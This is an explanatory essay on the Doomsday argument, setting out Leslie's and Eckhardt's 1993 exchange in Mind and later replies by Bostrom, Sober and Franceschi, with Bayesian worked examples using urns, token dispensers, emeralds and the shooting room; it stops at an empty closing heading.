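# Leslie's "Doom and Probabilities" and Eckhardt's Objection to the Doomsday Argument

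## The doomsday argument before the exchange

The Doomsday argument concerns how long humanity will last. It holds that our early place among all humans who will ever live should raise our probability that the total will be small. In 1993 the philosophy journal *Mind* published an attack on it, "Probability Theory and the Doomsday Argument", by William Eckhardt, who had left a doctorate in mathematics to become a trader. Directly after it came a three-page reply, "Doom and Probabilities", by John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada. They disagree over one premise, that a person may reason as if their place in the order of births had been drawn at random from those of all humans who will ever live.

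### Carter's idea and Leslie's argument

The idea came from Brandon Carter, the cosmologist who introduced the term "anthropic principle" in the 1970s for the point that the conditions we need to exist also bias what we observe. Carter presented the argument at a meeting in Cambridge in the early 1980s but did not publish it, for reasons he recalls in *Doomsday Revisited* (Carter, 2022). At first he assumed that population had always grown exponentially, doubling about once a generation, so that the people of the past were only about as numerous as the people then alive. On that assumption, if our place in human history is ordinary, roughly as many people would still be to come as had already lived, and growth would have to end abruptly within a few generations.

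Before he could publish, Carter learned from United Nations population estimates that this growth model was wrong. Earlier doublings took far longer than recent ones, and the people who have ever lived outnumber the living by about ten to one. The same reasoning then points to something like a hundred billion future lives, which could be spread over a very long time if the population were small. Carter gave up the population model but kept its underlying postulate, that each of us was equally likely beforehand to be any one of the humans who ever live.

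The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, reports that Leslie heard rumours of Carter's discovery from the physicist Frank Tipler, and credits Leslie with the first clear statement of the argument in print, in 1989. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, traces the argument to a single page of a book he published in 1989, and lists among his earliest papers on it one in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 1990 and one in *Mind* itself in 1992. Readers in 1993 had nothing by Carter on the argument to consult, so they had to work with Leslie's version. That version may differ slightly from Carter's. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, a later paper that works from Carter's published reasoning on other subjects, treats the usual comparison with balls in an urn as an oversimplification of his view. The astrophysicist Richard Gott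 published his own version in *Nature* in 1993. It leaves out the priors, which are the probabilities we would give to a short or a long human future before considering our own place in it.

### A ball from an urn

The doomsday argument is still easiest to explain by comparison with an urn. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, uses two urns, one holding ten balls and the other a million. The balls in each are numbered consecutively from 1. You don't know which urn is which, and you think both arrangements are equally likely. You draw a ball at random from the left-hand urn, and it is number 7.

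The left-hand urn is now much more likely to be the one with ten balls. Both urns contain a ball number 7, but the chance of drawing it at random is one in ten from the urn with ten balls and one in a million from the urn with a million.

Bayes' theorem turns this comparison into a number. It needs two inputs for each hypothesis. The *prior* is the probability we give the hypothesis before taking the evidence into account. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The output is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis once we have taken the evidence into account. In words: multiply the prior of a hypothesis by its likelihood, then divide by the sum of the same products for all the hypotheses under consideration. In symbols, with two hypotheses H1 and H2, evidence E, and a vertical bar for "given":

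P(H1 | E) = P(H1) × P(E | H1) / [P(H1) × P(E | H1) + P(H2) × P(E | H2)]

Let H1 be the hypothesis that the left-hand urn holds ten balls and H2 the hypothesis that it holds a million. Each has a prior of 1/2. The likelihoods of drawing number 7 are 1/10 and 1/1,000,000. So:

P(ten balls | number 7) = (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) = 0.05 / 0.0500005 ≈ 0.99999

The posterior for ten balls is about 99.999%.

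Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, writes the theorem as a rule about ratios, which shortens the calculation and shows more clearly what changes the odds. The odds between two hypotheses after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Here the odds start at 1 to 1 and the ratio of likelihoods is 100,000 to 1, so the odds end at 100,000 to 1.

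### From balls to births

The doomsday argument replaces the balls with people. A person's *birth rank* is their position in the order of all human births, which is around 60 billion for people alive at the start of this century. The total number of humans who will ever live corresponds to the number of balls in the urn.

Leslie's own presentation was informal. In a 1990 passage that Bostrom quotes, Leslie says that if humanity goes on to settle the galaxy, he might be among the first 0.00001 per cent of humans to live. If humanity is about to die out, he is a fairly typical human, because the population has grown so fast recently that a good share of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. He says that one should prefer to think one's position is typical unless there is evidence to the contrary.

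Bostrom gives a simplified numerical example in which the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion (H1) or 200 trillion (H2). Evidence other than your birth rank makes you fairly optimistic, so you give H1 a prior probability of 5% and H2 95%. You then take into account your birth rank, R, which is about 60 billion.

If there will be N humans in all, and your rank is like the number on a ball drawn at random, then each rank from 1 to N has a 1/N chance of being yours. You then multiply this likelihood by the prior probability that there will be N humans.

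| | H1: 200 billion | H2: 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood of rank R, 1/N | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Prior × likelihood | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0475 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Posterior | about 98% | about 2% |

The two products add up to 2.5475 × 10⁻¹³, so the probability of the smaller total rises from 0.05 to 2.5 divided by 2.5475, or about 0.981. In odds form, the prior odds for the smaller total are 1 to 19 and the likelihoods favour it by 1,000 to 1, so the posterior odds are 1,000 to 19 in its favour.

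The figure of 60 billion matters to this calculation only because it is lower than both totals. A rank of 300 billion would refute H1, but for any rank R below both totals, the likelihoods are 1/N. Historians of population could therefore halve or double their estimate of past births without changing the 98%.

Bostrom points out that evidence shifts the odds when it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other, even if it is improbable on both. This answers a common first reaction, that nothing can follow from an exact rank because any exact rank is improbable, and more so the more people there are. The calculation also works with the vaguer evidence that your rank is somewhere in the first 200 billion. That evidence has a likelihood of 1 on the smaller total and 1/1,000 on the larger, so the ratio is again 1,000 to 1 and the posterior is the same.

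Bostrom supports this with a thought experiment that Leslie also discusses. You sit in an isolation chamber and have forgotten your birth rank. With the same totals and priors, you should think it about 95% probable that your rank is higher than 200 billion, which would rule out H1. Your present 5% for H1 has to be the average of the probabilities you would give it after each possible discovery, weighted by how probable each discovery is. Since discovering a rank above 200 billion would reduce H1's probability to zero, discovering a rank of 200 billion or lower, which has a probability of only about 5%, must raise it almost to certainty.

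No one has ever been in such a chamber, and we all knew roughly when we were living before we heard of the argument. Bostrom replies that it does not matter when you got the evidence, as long as you have taken full account of it, and that people who estimate humanity's prospects have usually not considered their birth rank at all. This seems right, but it does not prove the premise, because the person in the chamber already assumes they could have had any rank.

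### What Leslie claimed for it

The argument raises the probability that humanity will end soon, but the result depends on the probability one starts with. Leslie insisted that it does not show that the end is near, and Bostrom agrees. Someone who at first gives the 200 billion total one chance in a million will, after the same thousandfold shift, give it about one chance in a thousand, and can still reasonably expect a long future. Leslie also thought that people could reduce the risk, and he hoped that those who accepted the argument would work harder to do so, for example by pushing for nuclear disarmament.

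The priors have to come from ordinary evidence about those dangers. In *The end is nigh*, a newspaper article from three years after the exchange, Leslie (1996) reviews nuclear war, engineered diseases, the loss of the ozone layer, runaway greenhouse warming and some stranger possibilities, such as an accident in a high-energy physics experiment. He estimates a risk of about 5% that humanity will die out within five centuries, a figure he calls a "guesstimate". He then applies the Doomsday argument, which raises the risk to 40%. A reader who thinks he has exaggerated one of the dangers, such as the loss of the ozone layer, can start with a lower prior and will get a lower final figure.

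Leslie's shift from 5% to 40% is also much smaller than the one in Bostrom's example. It changes the odds from 1 to 19 to 2 to 3, a factor of roughly 13, compared with Bostrom's factor of 1,000. The article gives no calculation for the 40%, so readers cannot check it step by step. Bostrom's factor is so large because his example allows only two totals, one a thousand times the other. He says this assumption is false, since a sensible person spreads some probability over many possible totals. Whatever the priors, the argument shifts probability from larger totals to smaller ones, unless the total is already certain.

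### The likelihood 1/N

That direction depends entirely on the likelihood. Bayes' theorem is not in dispute, and anyone may replace the 5% and 95% priors with better ones. The surprising result comes from setting the probability of having one's own rank to 1/N. Bostrom later based this step on his self-sampling assumption, the principle that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all observers in a suitable group, called the *reference class*. In the calculation above, the reference class consists of all humans, past, present and future. A different choice, such as one that left out our remote evolved descendants, would change N and could change the posterior.

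In the urn case, each of the N balls has a 1/N chance of being drawn because the draw is random. No such draw determined our birth ranks, so assigning the same probability to each birth rank needs a different justification.

Carter gives an everyday example of why this matters. Wheat is disappearing from a barn. One theory blames mice, another blames rats, and at first they seem equally plausible. You set a trap, and the first animal you catch is a mouse. If the trap catches mice and rats equally well, this is good evidence for the mouse theory, since a mouse would be the likely first catch if mice were the main culprits and an unlikely one if rats were. But if your only trap was an ordinary mousetrap, which has almost no chance of catching a rat, the first catch would almost certainly be a mouse on either theory, unless mice are very rare. The ratio of likelihoods is then about 1, so the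 odds don't change. Carter concludes that the theorem gives a valid result only if the likelihoods account for every way in which the method of observation selects what is observed.

He meant this as a warning to scientists in general, and the 1983 paper applies it to the evolution of life, but it also applies to birth rank. If you were equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N, the likelihoods differ by a factor of 1,000 and the 5% becomes 98%. If you would have had a rank of about 60 billion however many people come after you, the likelihoods are equal and the 5% stays at 5%. We can't tell from the arithmetic which description is right. Eckhardt rejected the first, objecting that a birth rank is not a random sample.

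## Eckhardt's objection that birth rank is not a random sample

Eckhardt made his case first in his six-page paper in *Mind* and then at greater length in *A Shooting-Room View of Doomsday* (Eckhardt 1997), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. In *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Paul Franceschi (2009) finds the same two objections in both papers. As he describes them, one is that people receive their birth ranks in order of time, so nothing picks a rank at random. The other is that no selection made today can take proper account of people who have not been born yet. The wording he quotes for each, including the example of a token dispenser, comes from the 1997 paper, so Leslie did not have it when he replied in 1993.

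Both objections concern the comparison with an urn. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Franceschi (2002) presents the two sides as rival arguments from analogy. Leslie compares us to a ball drawn from an urn, while Eckhardt compares us to the latest token from a machine that issues them in order. Each conclusion follows from its comparison, so they disagree about which comparison fits.

### The token dispenser

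Eckhardt's machine issues consecutively numbered tokens, one a minute. On each run it issues either 50 tokens, representing an early doom, or 100, representing a late one. Suppose you think the two totals are equally likely. You look at the machine in its twentieth minute and see it issue token 20.

You have learned nothing about the length of the run. A run of 50 is certain to produce token 20 in the twentieth minute, and so is a run of 100. Now suppose that someone lets the machine finish, tips the whole batch into a bag and draws one token at random, which also turns out to be number 20. This time the size of the batch matters:

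| | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Likelihood of seeing token 20 at minute 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Posterior | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Likelihood of drawing token 20 from the whole batch | 1/50 | 1/100 |
| Posterior | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The posterior for the drawn token comes from the usual formula:

P(50 tokens | drew number 20) = (1/2 × 1/50) / (1/2 × 1/50 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 0.01 / 0.015 = 2/3

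The odds stay even until the fifty-first minute, when the dispenser either releases token 51, which rules out the short run, or releases nothing, which rules out the long one. If human births are like this, a rank of 60 billion rules out every total below 60 billion but has no bearing on the choice between larger ones.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) derives the same result from the probability that a particular observer, Alice, exists. The description of Alice covers everything about her, including her knowledge that her birth rank is k. If the total number of people who ever live, N, is at least k, the person at rank k has some small probability, ε, of matching the rest of the description, and ε does not depend on N.

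We could instead leave the rank out of Alice's description. She could then occupy any of N places in the order of births, so the probability that she exists increases in proportion to N. Her rank, added as separate evidence, has likelihood 1/N, which cancels that increase. In the dispenser example, a batch of 100 has twice as many places for Alice as a batch of 50, which exactly offsets the halved chance that any one place is hers.

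The doomsday calculation includes the factor 1/N but not the factor N, so Leslie needs a reason to leave N out. Bostrom reports one, which is that nobody could have discovered that they did not exist, because a merely possible person never finds themselves anywhere. On this view, being alive is no evidence of how many people there will be.

### The minute at which you look

In the dispenser case, the odds stay the same because you looked at minute 20 for reasons unrelated to the length of the run. An example that Bostrom designed for a different purpose shows how much this independence matters.

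A new washing machine will stop at some moment in its first hour, and you think every moment equally likely. You come back after 15 minutes and find it still running. The chance that it will still be running at the 45-minute mark is one in three, because 15 of the remaining 45 minutes come after that mark.

Suppose instead that a computer has read the machine's hidden timer and chosen the moment of your inspection at random from the time the machine will run. You were bound to find it running, so finding it running is not evidence of how long it will run. The time on the clock is now evidence, because an inspection at any given early moment is more probable if the run is short. By Bayes' theorem, the one in three falls to about one in five. If you inspect the machine after two minutes and five seconds, the chance that it will stop within the next ten minutes is about 52%, compared with 17%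 if you had wandered in at that moment.

The same change would turn the token dispenser into a doomsday argument. If someone chose your minute at random from all the minutes of the run, the likelihoods of getting token 20 would again be 1/50 and 1/100, even though the tokens still came out in order.

Franceschi argues against Eckhardt using a device that ejects balls from an urn. The urn contains either 10 or 1,000 numbered balls, with even odds. The device first draws a ball at random, without showing it to you. It then ejects balls in numerical order, one a second, starting with number 1 and stopping when it reaches the number it drew. If it stops at number 5, the probability of the small urn rises from 50% to about 99%, because the likelihood of stopping there is 1/10 for the small urn and 1/1,000 for the large one. The last ball ejected stands for you, and the balls before it stand for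 everyone born earlier. Since the device chose the stopping number at random, a rank can depend on order in time and still be random.

That is enough to refute the bare inference from "in order" to "not random". Franceschi also rejects the token dispenser as a serious model of our position, which seems too quick. His device gives a shift because it contains a random draw, and the example gives no reason to think that human births involve anything similar. He is more cautious in his 2002 draft, where he says that we have neither evidence of a draw before the first human, such as God gathering all the future souls and assigning their ranks by lot, nor proof that there wasn't one. He concludes only that a shift "possibly" follows, and suggests that the draw will seem more plausible to people who believe in souls.

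Eckhardt's dispenser comparison takes your time of birth for granted. Given that you were born when you were, your rank was bound to be around 60 billion, whatever happens afterwards. Leslie instead treats the date as part of the evidence. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Elliott Sober reconstructs Leslie's premise as the claim that "my now existing in the year 2000" can be treated as the result of a random draw from all humans who ever exist. The probability of that date then depends on how many people there will be. Eckhardt's comparison also makes you an observer outside the machine, when you are like one of the tokens. It fits our position only if the thought that you might have been born later is meaningless, or has no bearing on your probabilities.

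### Sober's demand for a mechanism

Two later writers revived the objection from order. In *Mind* in 2002, George Sowers imagined someone with a stopwatch drawing unmarked balls from an urn, one a minute, numbering them in the order drawn and stopping after an arbitrary time. If the last ball is numbered 7, that is no evidence of how many are left. *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments* (2007), a reply to Sowers in the same journal, rejects his conclusion that a living person is not a random sample. It also finds that his experiment amounts to a probability model that Dennis Dieks had already developed. Bostrom credits Dieks with being the first to notice that N and 1/N cancel.

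Sober's 2003 version of the objection is more demanding. He does not object to urn models as such, but thinks they are appropriate only where there is a chance process for them to represent. Leslie had tried to answer this kind of complaint in 1996 with everyday examples. In one, Jim and Mike drive equally often in the same city, and Jim has had twenty accidents while Mike has had none. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because in repeated draws from an urn with one ball for each man, Jim's ball would come out twenty times in a row only about once in a million tries. The urn is a good comparison even though accidents are not assigned by drawing balls.

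Sober agrees that it is, because each driver has some propensity to have accidents, and the probabilities describe those propensities. He then asks what has the propensity to give him a random place in human history, and answers, "There is no such mechanism." *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, an essay in the London Review of Books, makes the related point that our standard examples of randomness, such as dice and roulette wheels, are devices people built to be random.

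This reply is strong if the 1/N in the doomsday argument has to describe a physical process, but weaker if the 1/N is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief, which is how Bostrom later interpreted the premise. For example, if you have forgotten the last digit of a friend's telephone number, you may reasonably give each digit a probability of 1/10, even if the telephone company issued its numbers strictly in order.

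Sober would still want to know what justifies the equal probabilities, since we have plenty of experience with telephone numbers but none with birth ranks. The usual substitute for experience is the *principle of indifference*, which tells us to spread probability evenly over the possibilities when we have no reason to favour any. Sober rejects it, partly because it doesn't tell us which possibilities to spread the probability over. Gott's version of the doomsday argument treats the present as a random moment in the history of our species, and Leslie's treats a person as a random member of it. These assumptions conflict because population has grown enormously.

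Sober also argues that Leslie's premise is false, not just unsupported. If the moment you join something is a random moment in its history, then things you join early should tend to end early. Sober joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and belonged to the American Philosophical Association by the time he was a professor. Suppose that both began at the same time and both still exist. Leslie's reasoning then implies that the coin collectors will probably disband first. Sober sees no such tendency among organisations, or among the cities people visit and the magazines they read. For the tendency to exist, joining would have to set off something like a time bomb.

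Sober gives no counts, although the pattern he describes is surely the usual one. A larger difficulty is that we know why children join coin clubs and professors join philosophical associations. Leslie recommended treating one's position as typical only when there is no evidence to the contrary, and here there is plenty. Testing birth rank directly would require one person who has belonged to many species, and Sober accepts that nobody can run such a test.

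### People not yet born

Even if there were a random draw, Eckhardt's other objection would still apply, because a draw has to take place at some time, and people who do not exist yet cannot be in it. In 1997 he asked how the selection of a random rank could "give the appropriate weight to unborn members of the population".

Franceschi illustrates this with another urn. Someone tosses a fair coin and, however it lands, puts ten balls numbered 1 to 10 into the urn. If it landed heads, they will add another 990 later. You draw before then and get number 5. The likelihood of that draw is 1/10 on either hypothesis, since the urn held ten balls when you drew, so the probability that the final total is ten stays at 50%. If heads had instead meant that all 1,000 balls were there from the start, that probability would have risen to 99%.

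Franceschi rightly considers this the stronger of Eckhardt's objections. Even if we grant Leslie a random draw, the odds do not change, because the later balls could not have been drawn. A hidden draw like the one in Franceschi's device makes no difference unless it includes those balls.

Franceschi links this urn to *indeterminism*, the view that the present state of the world does not fix what will happen. Leslie acknowledged in his reply that indeterminism is a potentially serious difficulty. But the two problems are separate, because in Franceschi's urn the coin lands before you draw. The final number of balls is therefore already settled, yet there is still no shift.

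His 2002 draft partly answers Eckhardt with a device that makes its selection gradually. The device ejects balls in order, and before each one it picks a random number from those not yet used. If the number matches the next ball, the device ejects that ball and stops. It picks from numbers up to 1,000 until a coin toss, at some point before ball 10, decides whether the urn will hold 10 balls or 1,000.

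In Franceschi's example, a coin toss at the sixth ball sets the total at ten, and the device stops at the seventh ball. Given that the device had not stopped by the fifth ball, its chance of stopping at the seventh was 1/5 with a total of ten and 1/995 with a total of a thousand. Someone who saw it stop there, but did not see the coin, should give the total of ten a probability of 99.5%. A random selection can therefore begin before the total is settled and still shift probability toward the smaller total.

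All of that shift comes from what the device does after the coin lands. If the device had stopped at ball 3, before the coin toss, the odds would have been even. People alive today are in that position if the length of human history is still undetermined. Franceschi claims only to have weakened Eckhardt's point, since his device does not cover every kind of indeterminism.

That leaves the choice between an urn that is full from the start and one that someone may fill up later. In the 2009 paper, Franceschi says that neither Leslie nor Eckhardt gives an objective reason for preferring his own model, and he assigns each model a probability of 1/2. The probability of drawing number 5 is then 1/10 if the total is ten, and 0.0505 (the average of 1/1,000 and 1/10) if it is a thousand. Drawing it raises the probability of the small total from 50% to about 66%, compared with about 99% if the urn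 is certain to be full from the start. But the even split is another use of the principle of indifference, and Sober would reject it for the same reason as before. Someone who is sure that they could not have been any of the people born later should give the full urn no weight and stay at 50%.

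## Leslie's reply in "Doom and Probabilities"

Leslie's *Doom and Probabilities* (1993) keeps the comparison with an urn but replaces the numbered balls with names. If someone draws the names one at a time, the place at which yours comes out corresponds to your birth rank, and an early place favours a small total, as a low number did with the balls. But every name has to be in the urn when the drawing starts, including the names of people who will not be born for thousands of years. Eckhardt's objection about the unborn applies to this requirement.

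### The emeralds

Leslie answers that objection in *The End of the World*, published in 1996, three years after the exchange. He imagines an experiment in which the organisers give emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 others in a later century, when the first three are long dead. You know the plan and have an emerald, but you don't know which of the two centuries you are in. Leslie asks which one you should bet on.

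If every recipient bets on the later century, 5,000 of them win and three lose. The odds are therefore 5,000 to 3 that you are in the later century, a probability of about 99.94%. Leslie thinks it is a mistake to reason that you can ignore the 5,000 because, if this is the earlier century, they do not exist yet and you had no chance of being one of them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people living at different times can never be grouped together when calculating probabilities, but a weaker defence of the doomsday argument. Unlike us, the recipients do not know their date. The organisers also fixed both numbers in advance, so the recipients are working out their place in a known total, whereas in the doomsday argument we use our known place to infer the total.

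We can change the case to remove both differences. Suppose the organisers will toss a fair coin at the end of the first century and hand out the other 5,000 emeralds only if it lands heads. You have an emerald and know that this is the first century. If you reason as a random recipient, the likelihood of being in the first century is 1 if the coin lands tails and 3/5,003 if it lands heads. You should then give odds of 5,003 to 3 that the coin will land tails. Yet over many repetitions, first-century recipients who bet on tails would win only about half their bets. Counting winners and losers supported Leslie in the original case, but here it goes against him when we count the people who know what you know.

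### A total that nothing has settled

Until someone tosses that coin, there may be no fact about how many people will receive emeralds. Leslie had raised this difficulty himself in 1993. Franceschi quotes a sentence in which Leslie mentions the "potentially much stronger objection" that the number of names in the urn "has not yet been firmly settled because the world is indeterministic".

An ordinary urn contains a definite number of names, even if you don't know what it is. In an indeterministic world, the total number of humans may not be settled yet. Franceschi reports that Leslie thinks this would weaken the argument considerably. Leslie (1997) repeats the concession in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, but says the argument can still give us reason to be cautious about believing that a long future "is as good as determined".

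An example with invented numbers shows how the argument could lose much, but not all, of its force. Suppose the total number of names will be either ten or 1,000, and you think three cases equally likely: the total is already practically fixed at ten, it is already practically fixed at 1,000, or it is still open and a fair coin will decide it later. In the open case, assume that only the first ten names are in the urn when yours comes out, as in Franceschi's urn with balls added later. Your name comes out fifth.

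| | Fixed at 10 | Fixed at 1,000 | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Likelihood of fifth place | 1/10 | 1/1,000 | 1/10 |
| Posterior | 49.75% | 0.5% | 49.75% |

The probability of the large total starts at 50%, counting half of the open case, and falls to about 25%. It would have fallen to 1% if you had been sure that the total was fixed one way or the other, and stayed at 50% if you had been sure that the matter was open. So the argument most affects the estimates of people who think that humanity is more or less bound to spread through the galaxy, and doesn't change the estimate of someone who is sure that the question is still open.

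Leslie kept this view in later work. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) writes of people accepting the argument "even in a weakened form", and says that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. In his 2008 paper on infinite afterlives, he gives two replies to the worry that we would be absurdly early in an endless series of experiences. One is that reasoning of this kind may be unable to support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world.

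In a footnote to *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom does not accept Leslie's concession that indeterminism would seriously weaken the argument. He gives no reason there, but his reading of the premise as a claim about credence suggests one. You can be just as unsure about a total that is already fixed as about one that is not, and Bayes' theorem takes the same inputs either way. But Leslie had a motive for making the concession, which can be seen in his shooting room thought experiment.

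### The shooting room

A group of people enters a room, and someone throws two fair dice. If they land double six, everyone in the room dies and the experiment ends. Otherwise the group leaves unharmed and a new group, ten times as large, comes in. This continues until a double six comes up. You are in the room, you don't know how many groups came before yours, and someone is about to throw the dice. How likely are you to survive?

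The chance of a double six is 1/36, so your chance of survival seems to be 35/36, or about 97%. But the last group is always at least nine times as large as all the earlier groups together, so once the experiment ends, at least 90% of the people who entered the room will have died there. If you are a typical one of them, you should expect to die.

Leslie's answer depends on whether the dice are indeterministic. If they are, nothing has yet settled how many people will enter the room, and he puts your probability of survival at 35/36. If the outcome is already fixed, he thinks you should expect to die. Without the concession about indeterminism, he would face the awkward result of having to be 90% confident of a double six from dice that he knows are fair and that nobody has thrown.

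Eckhardt gave 35/36 in both cases in his 1997 paper. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, a later paper on the puzzle, describes his version, in which nobody is shot and each player bets $100 that the dice will not land double six. Eckhardt says you should not think of yourself as a random player until you have lost. Before the throw, you have only about a 3% chance of ending up in the losing majority.

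We can check his figure by putting a limit on the game. Let one person play in the first round and nine in the second, so that a game that reaches the second round has ten players in all, and stop after that round whatever the dice show. In 1,296 games, on average:

| How the game goes | Games | Players | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double six in round 1 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Double six in round 2 | 35 | 350 | 315 |
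| No double six | 1,225 | 12,250 | 0 |
| Total | 1,296 | 12,636 | 351 |

In the games that end with a double six, 351 of the 386 players lose, or about 91%. But most players are in games that reach the limit without a double six, and of all 12,636 players, exactly one in 36 loses. Both figures are correct, but a player about to bet needs the second.

This count does not depend on whether the dice are indeterministic. The organisers could have thrown them all a week earlier and sealed the results in envelopes, and one player in 36 would still lose. This favours Eckhardt over Leslie, at least for the game with a limit.

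Leslie could object that the count gives more weight to longer games because they have more players. This weighting is reasonable if the organisers call players from a waiting crowd, since you are then more likely to be called if the game is long. With births, the extra weight is the factor N, which Leslie leaves out. If we leave it out here and treat you as a random player in whichever single game takes place, your chance of losing is about 5.2% instead of 2.8%. He would still need a separate reason for leaving out the weight when the dice are deterministic and including it when they are not.

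The economist Robin Hanson made a similar complaint in the online discussion *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room* (1996). He calls the room an explicit counter-example to the doomsday argument, because a person in it knows something that makes the argument irrelevant to them. He says that Leslie accepts this and replies that we have no such knowledge about our own situation. Hanson agrees that the room is a counter-example but thinks Leslie is wrong to explain it by "non-determinism". A simpler explanation is that the player knows the chance of disaster in each round, whereas nobody knows the chance that humanity will destroy itself in the next century.

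Eckhardt's answer also has a problem in the original game, which has no limit. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* adds a meeting at the end, where all the players gather to hear the results. At that meeting, you would apparently be right to think it at least 90% likely that you had lost. Before the throw, you know that the game is certain to end and that you will then think this whatever happens, so it seems irrational to put your chance of losing at 3% now. Eckhardt's pair of answers violates *reflection*, the principle that today's credence should match the credence you expect to have later.

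The philosophers Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock tried to repair this by giving everyone who might play a place in a queue. In *The shooting-room paradox and conditionalizing on measurably challenged sets* (1999), they show that only the argument for 1/36 is valid with an ordinary probability distribution, in which the probabilities of all the places add up to 1. With such a distribution, you cannot think every place in an endless queue equally likely, so you will not always think at the meeting that you have probably lost. On average, your credence there that you have lost is 1/36, the same as before the throw.

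Under this repair, people in the same position can't all be right about the queue. Suppose that each of a million people thinks they have a 1% chance of being in the first hundred places. Each would consider it fair to bet one cent to win 99 cents. But only a hundred of them can win, so together they win $99 and lose $9,999. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* traces the whole difficulty to the expected number of players, which is infinite because each round is ten times as large as the last and only slightly less likely to happen. If players win only on a double six, the average game has about 1.35 players and the paradox disappears. The paper concludes that a fully satisfying solution to the original is unlikely to be found.

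The case for certain death is therefore weaker than it first appears, even with deterministic dice, because it requires a population that could keep growing tenfold without end. If there is any limit on human numbers, the game with a limit is the better model.

### Choosing the reference class

Leslie also had to say who counts as human, and whether remote descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence would. According to Franceschi, Leslie answers in both the 1993 reply and the 1996 book that you can choose the reference class more or less freely, as long as you avoid extremes and adjust the prior probabilities accordingly.

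In the book, Leslie first played down the problem of choosing a class, saying that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it". The next few centuries will be heavily populated if there is no disaster, and he saw little chance that people would transfer human thought to machines in that time and call the machines human. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many people who had studied the question expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. Bostrom also suspected that the difficulty of choosing a class might be a sign that the argument itself was flawed.

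Leslie's main defence is an analogy with coloured balls. Suppose you draw a red ball at random from an urn that also holds green ones. You can treat it as a red ball and ask how many red balls there are, or treat it as a red-or-green ball and ask how many red and green balls there are in total. Your prior will differ for the two questions, but Bayes' theorem works for both. Leslie says that, in the same way, someone interested only in two-armed humans may leave out the three-armed ones.

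Franceschi uses the colours to make the conclusion less frightening. The red balls stand for our own subspecies, and the green ones for a more advanced successor that may join the urn later. The doomsday argument could then apply to the red balls alone, and if our subspecies ended early, its successor could still survive. Combining the two kinds of urn with the presence or absence of green balls gives him four cases. He assigns each a probability of 1/4 and finds only one of them terrifying. But these probabilities are not a usable estimate of the risk of extinction, because they come from the principle of indifference and because he treats an urn that is full from the start as if it had to be a small one.

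It is harder to see how Leslie can exclude absurd reference classes. One such class is everyone born in the week of your birth or later. If humanity lasts another century, you are remarkably early in that class, which seems to be a reason to expect humanity to end in the week you were born. Leslie replies, crediting Carter, that the prior probability of this is tiny. With about 2.5 million births a week, there would be some 13 billion in a century, so the class shifts the odds by a factor of about 5,000. If the prior is one in a hundred million, the posterior is only about one in 20,000. That is too small to worry anyone, but it is still about 5,000 times the prior because of where you chose to start counting.

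Bostrom's counterexample shows the problem without an absurd class. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does. On ordinary evidence, you think there is a 25% chance that this will happen before 2100. You can now apply the doomsday argument to all humans or only to those who know about Crick and Watson. Bostrom gives no totals, so the ones below are invented:

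| Reference class | Total if extinct before 2100 | Total if extinct much later | Posterior for extinction before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 70 billion | 700 billion | 77% |
| Humans who know | 1 billion | 100 billion | 97% |

Here both populations end on the same day, so the two classes can't be answers to different questions, as they were with the balls. You have one prior for one event, but you get two incompatible posteriors. Bringing the 97% down to 77% would require a prior of about 3%, but your prior was 25%. Bostrom says that numbers chosen this way are arbitrary and are not your priors.

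The 3% is less arbitrary than it looks. Suppose you start with all humans as your class and treat your knowledge of Crick and Watson as evidence. With the totals in the table, one human in 70 has this knowledge if extinction comes early, and one in seven if it comes late. Learning that you are one of them therefore cuts the odds of early extinction tenfold, from 1:3 to 1:30, which is a probability of about 3%. If you then narrow the class to the people who know, the odds of early extinction rise a hundredfold, which again gives a probability of 77%.

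The same correction deals with another of Bostrom's cases, in which a person with haemophilia wonders whether gene therapy will soon eliminate the condition. If they counted only haemophiliacs, they would have a special reason to think it will, because their own place among haemophiliacs would then be less unusually early. Bostrom thinks they have no such reason. If they start from all humans, and the total number is the same either way, they are more likely to have haemophilia if the condition lasts, and this exactly cancels the shift towards early elimination.

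The priors can therefore be adjusted consistently, but Leslie loses the freedom he wanted, because the answer for every narrower class depends on the starting class. With the coloured balls, the starting class is everything in the urn, since the ball was drawn from it, and Leslie can then sort the balls by colour however he likes. Human births involve no such draw to settle the starting class. Bostrom argues that the class cannot be so wide that it includes rocks or so narrow that it leaves out everyone born before you, but many classes fall between those limits.

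## Bostrom's reconstruction in Anthropic Bias

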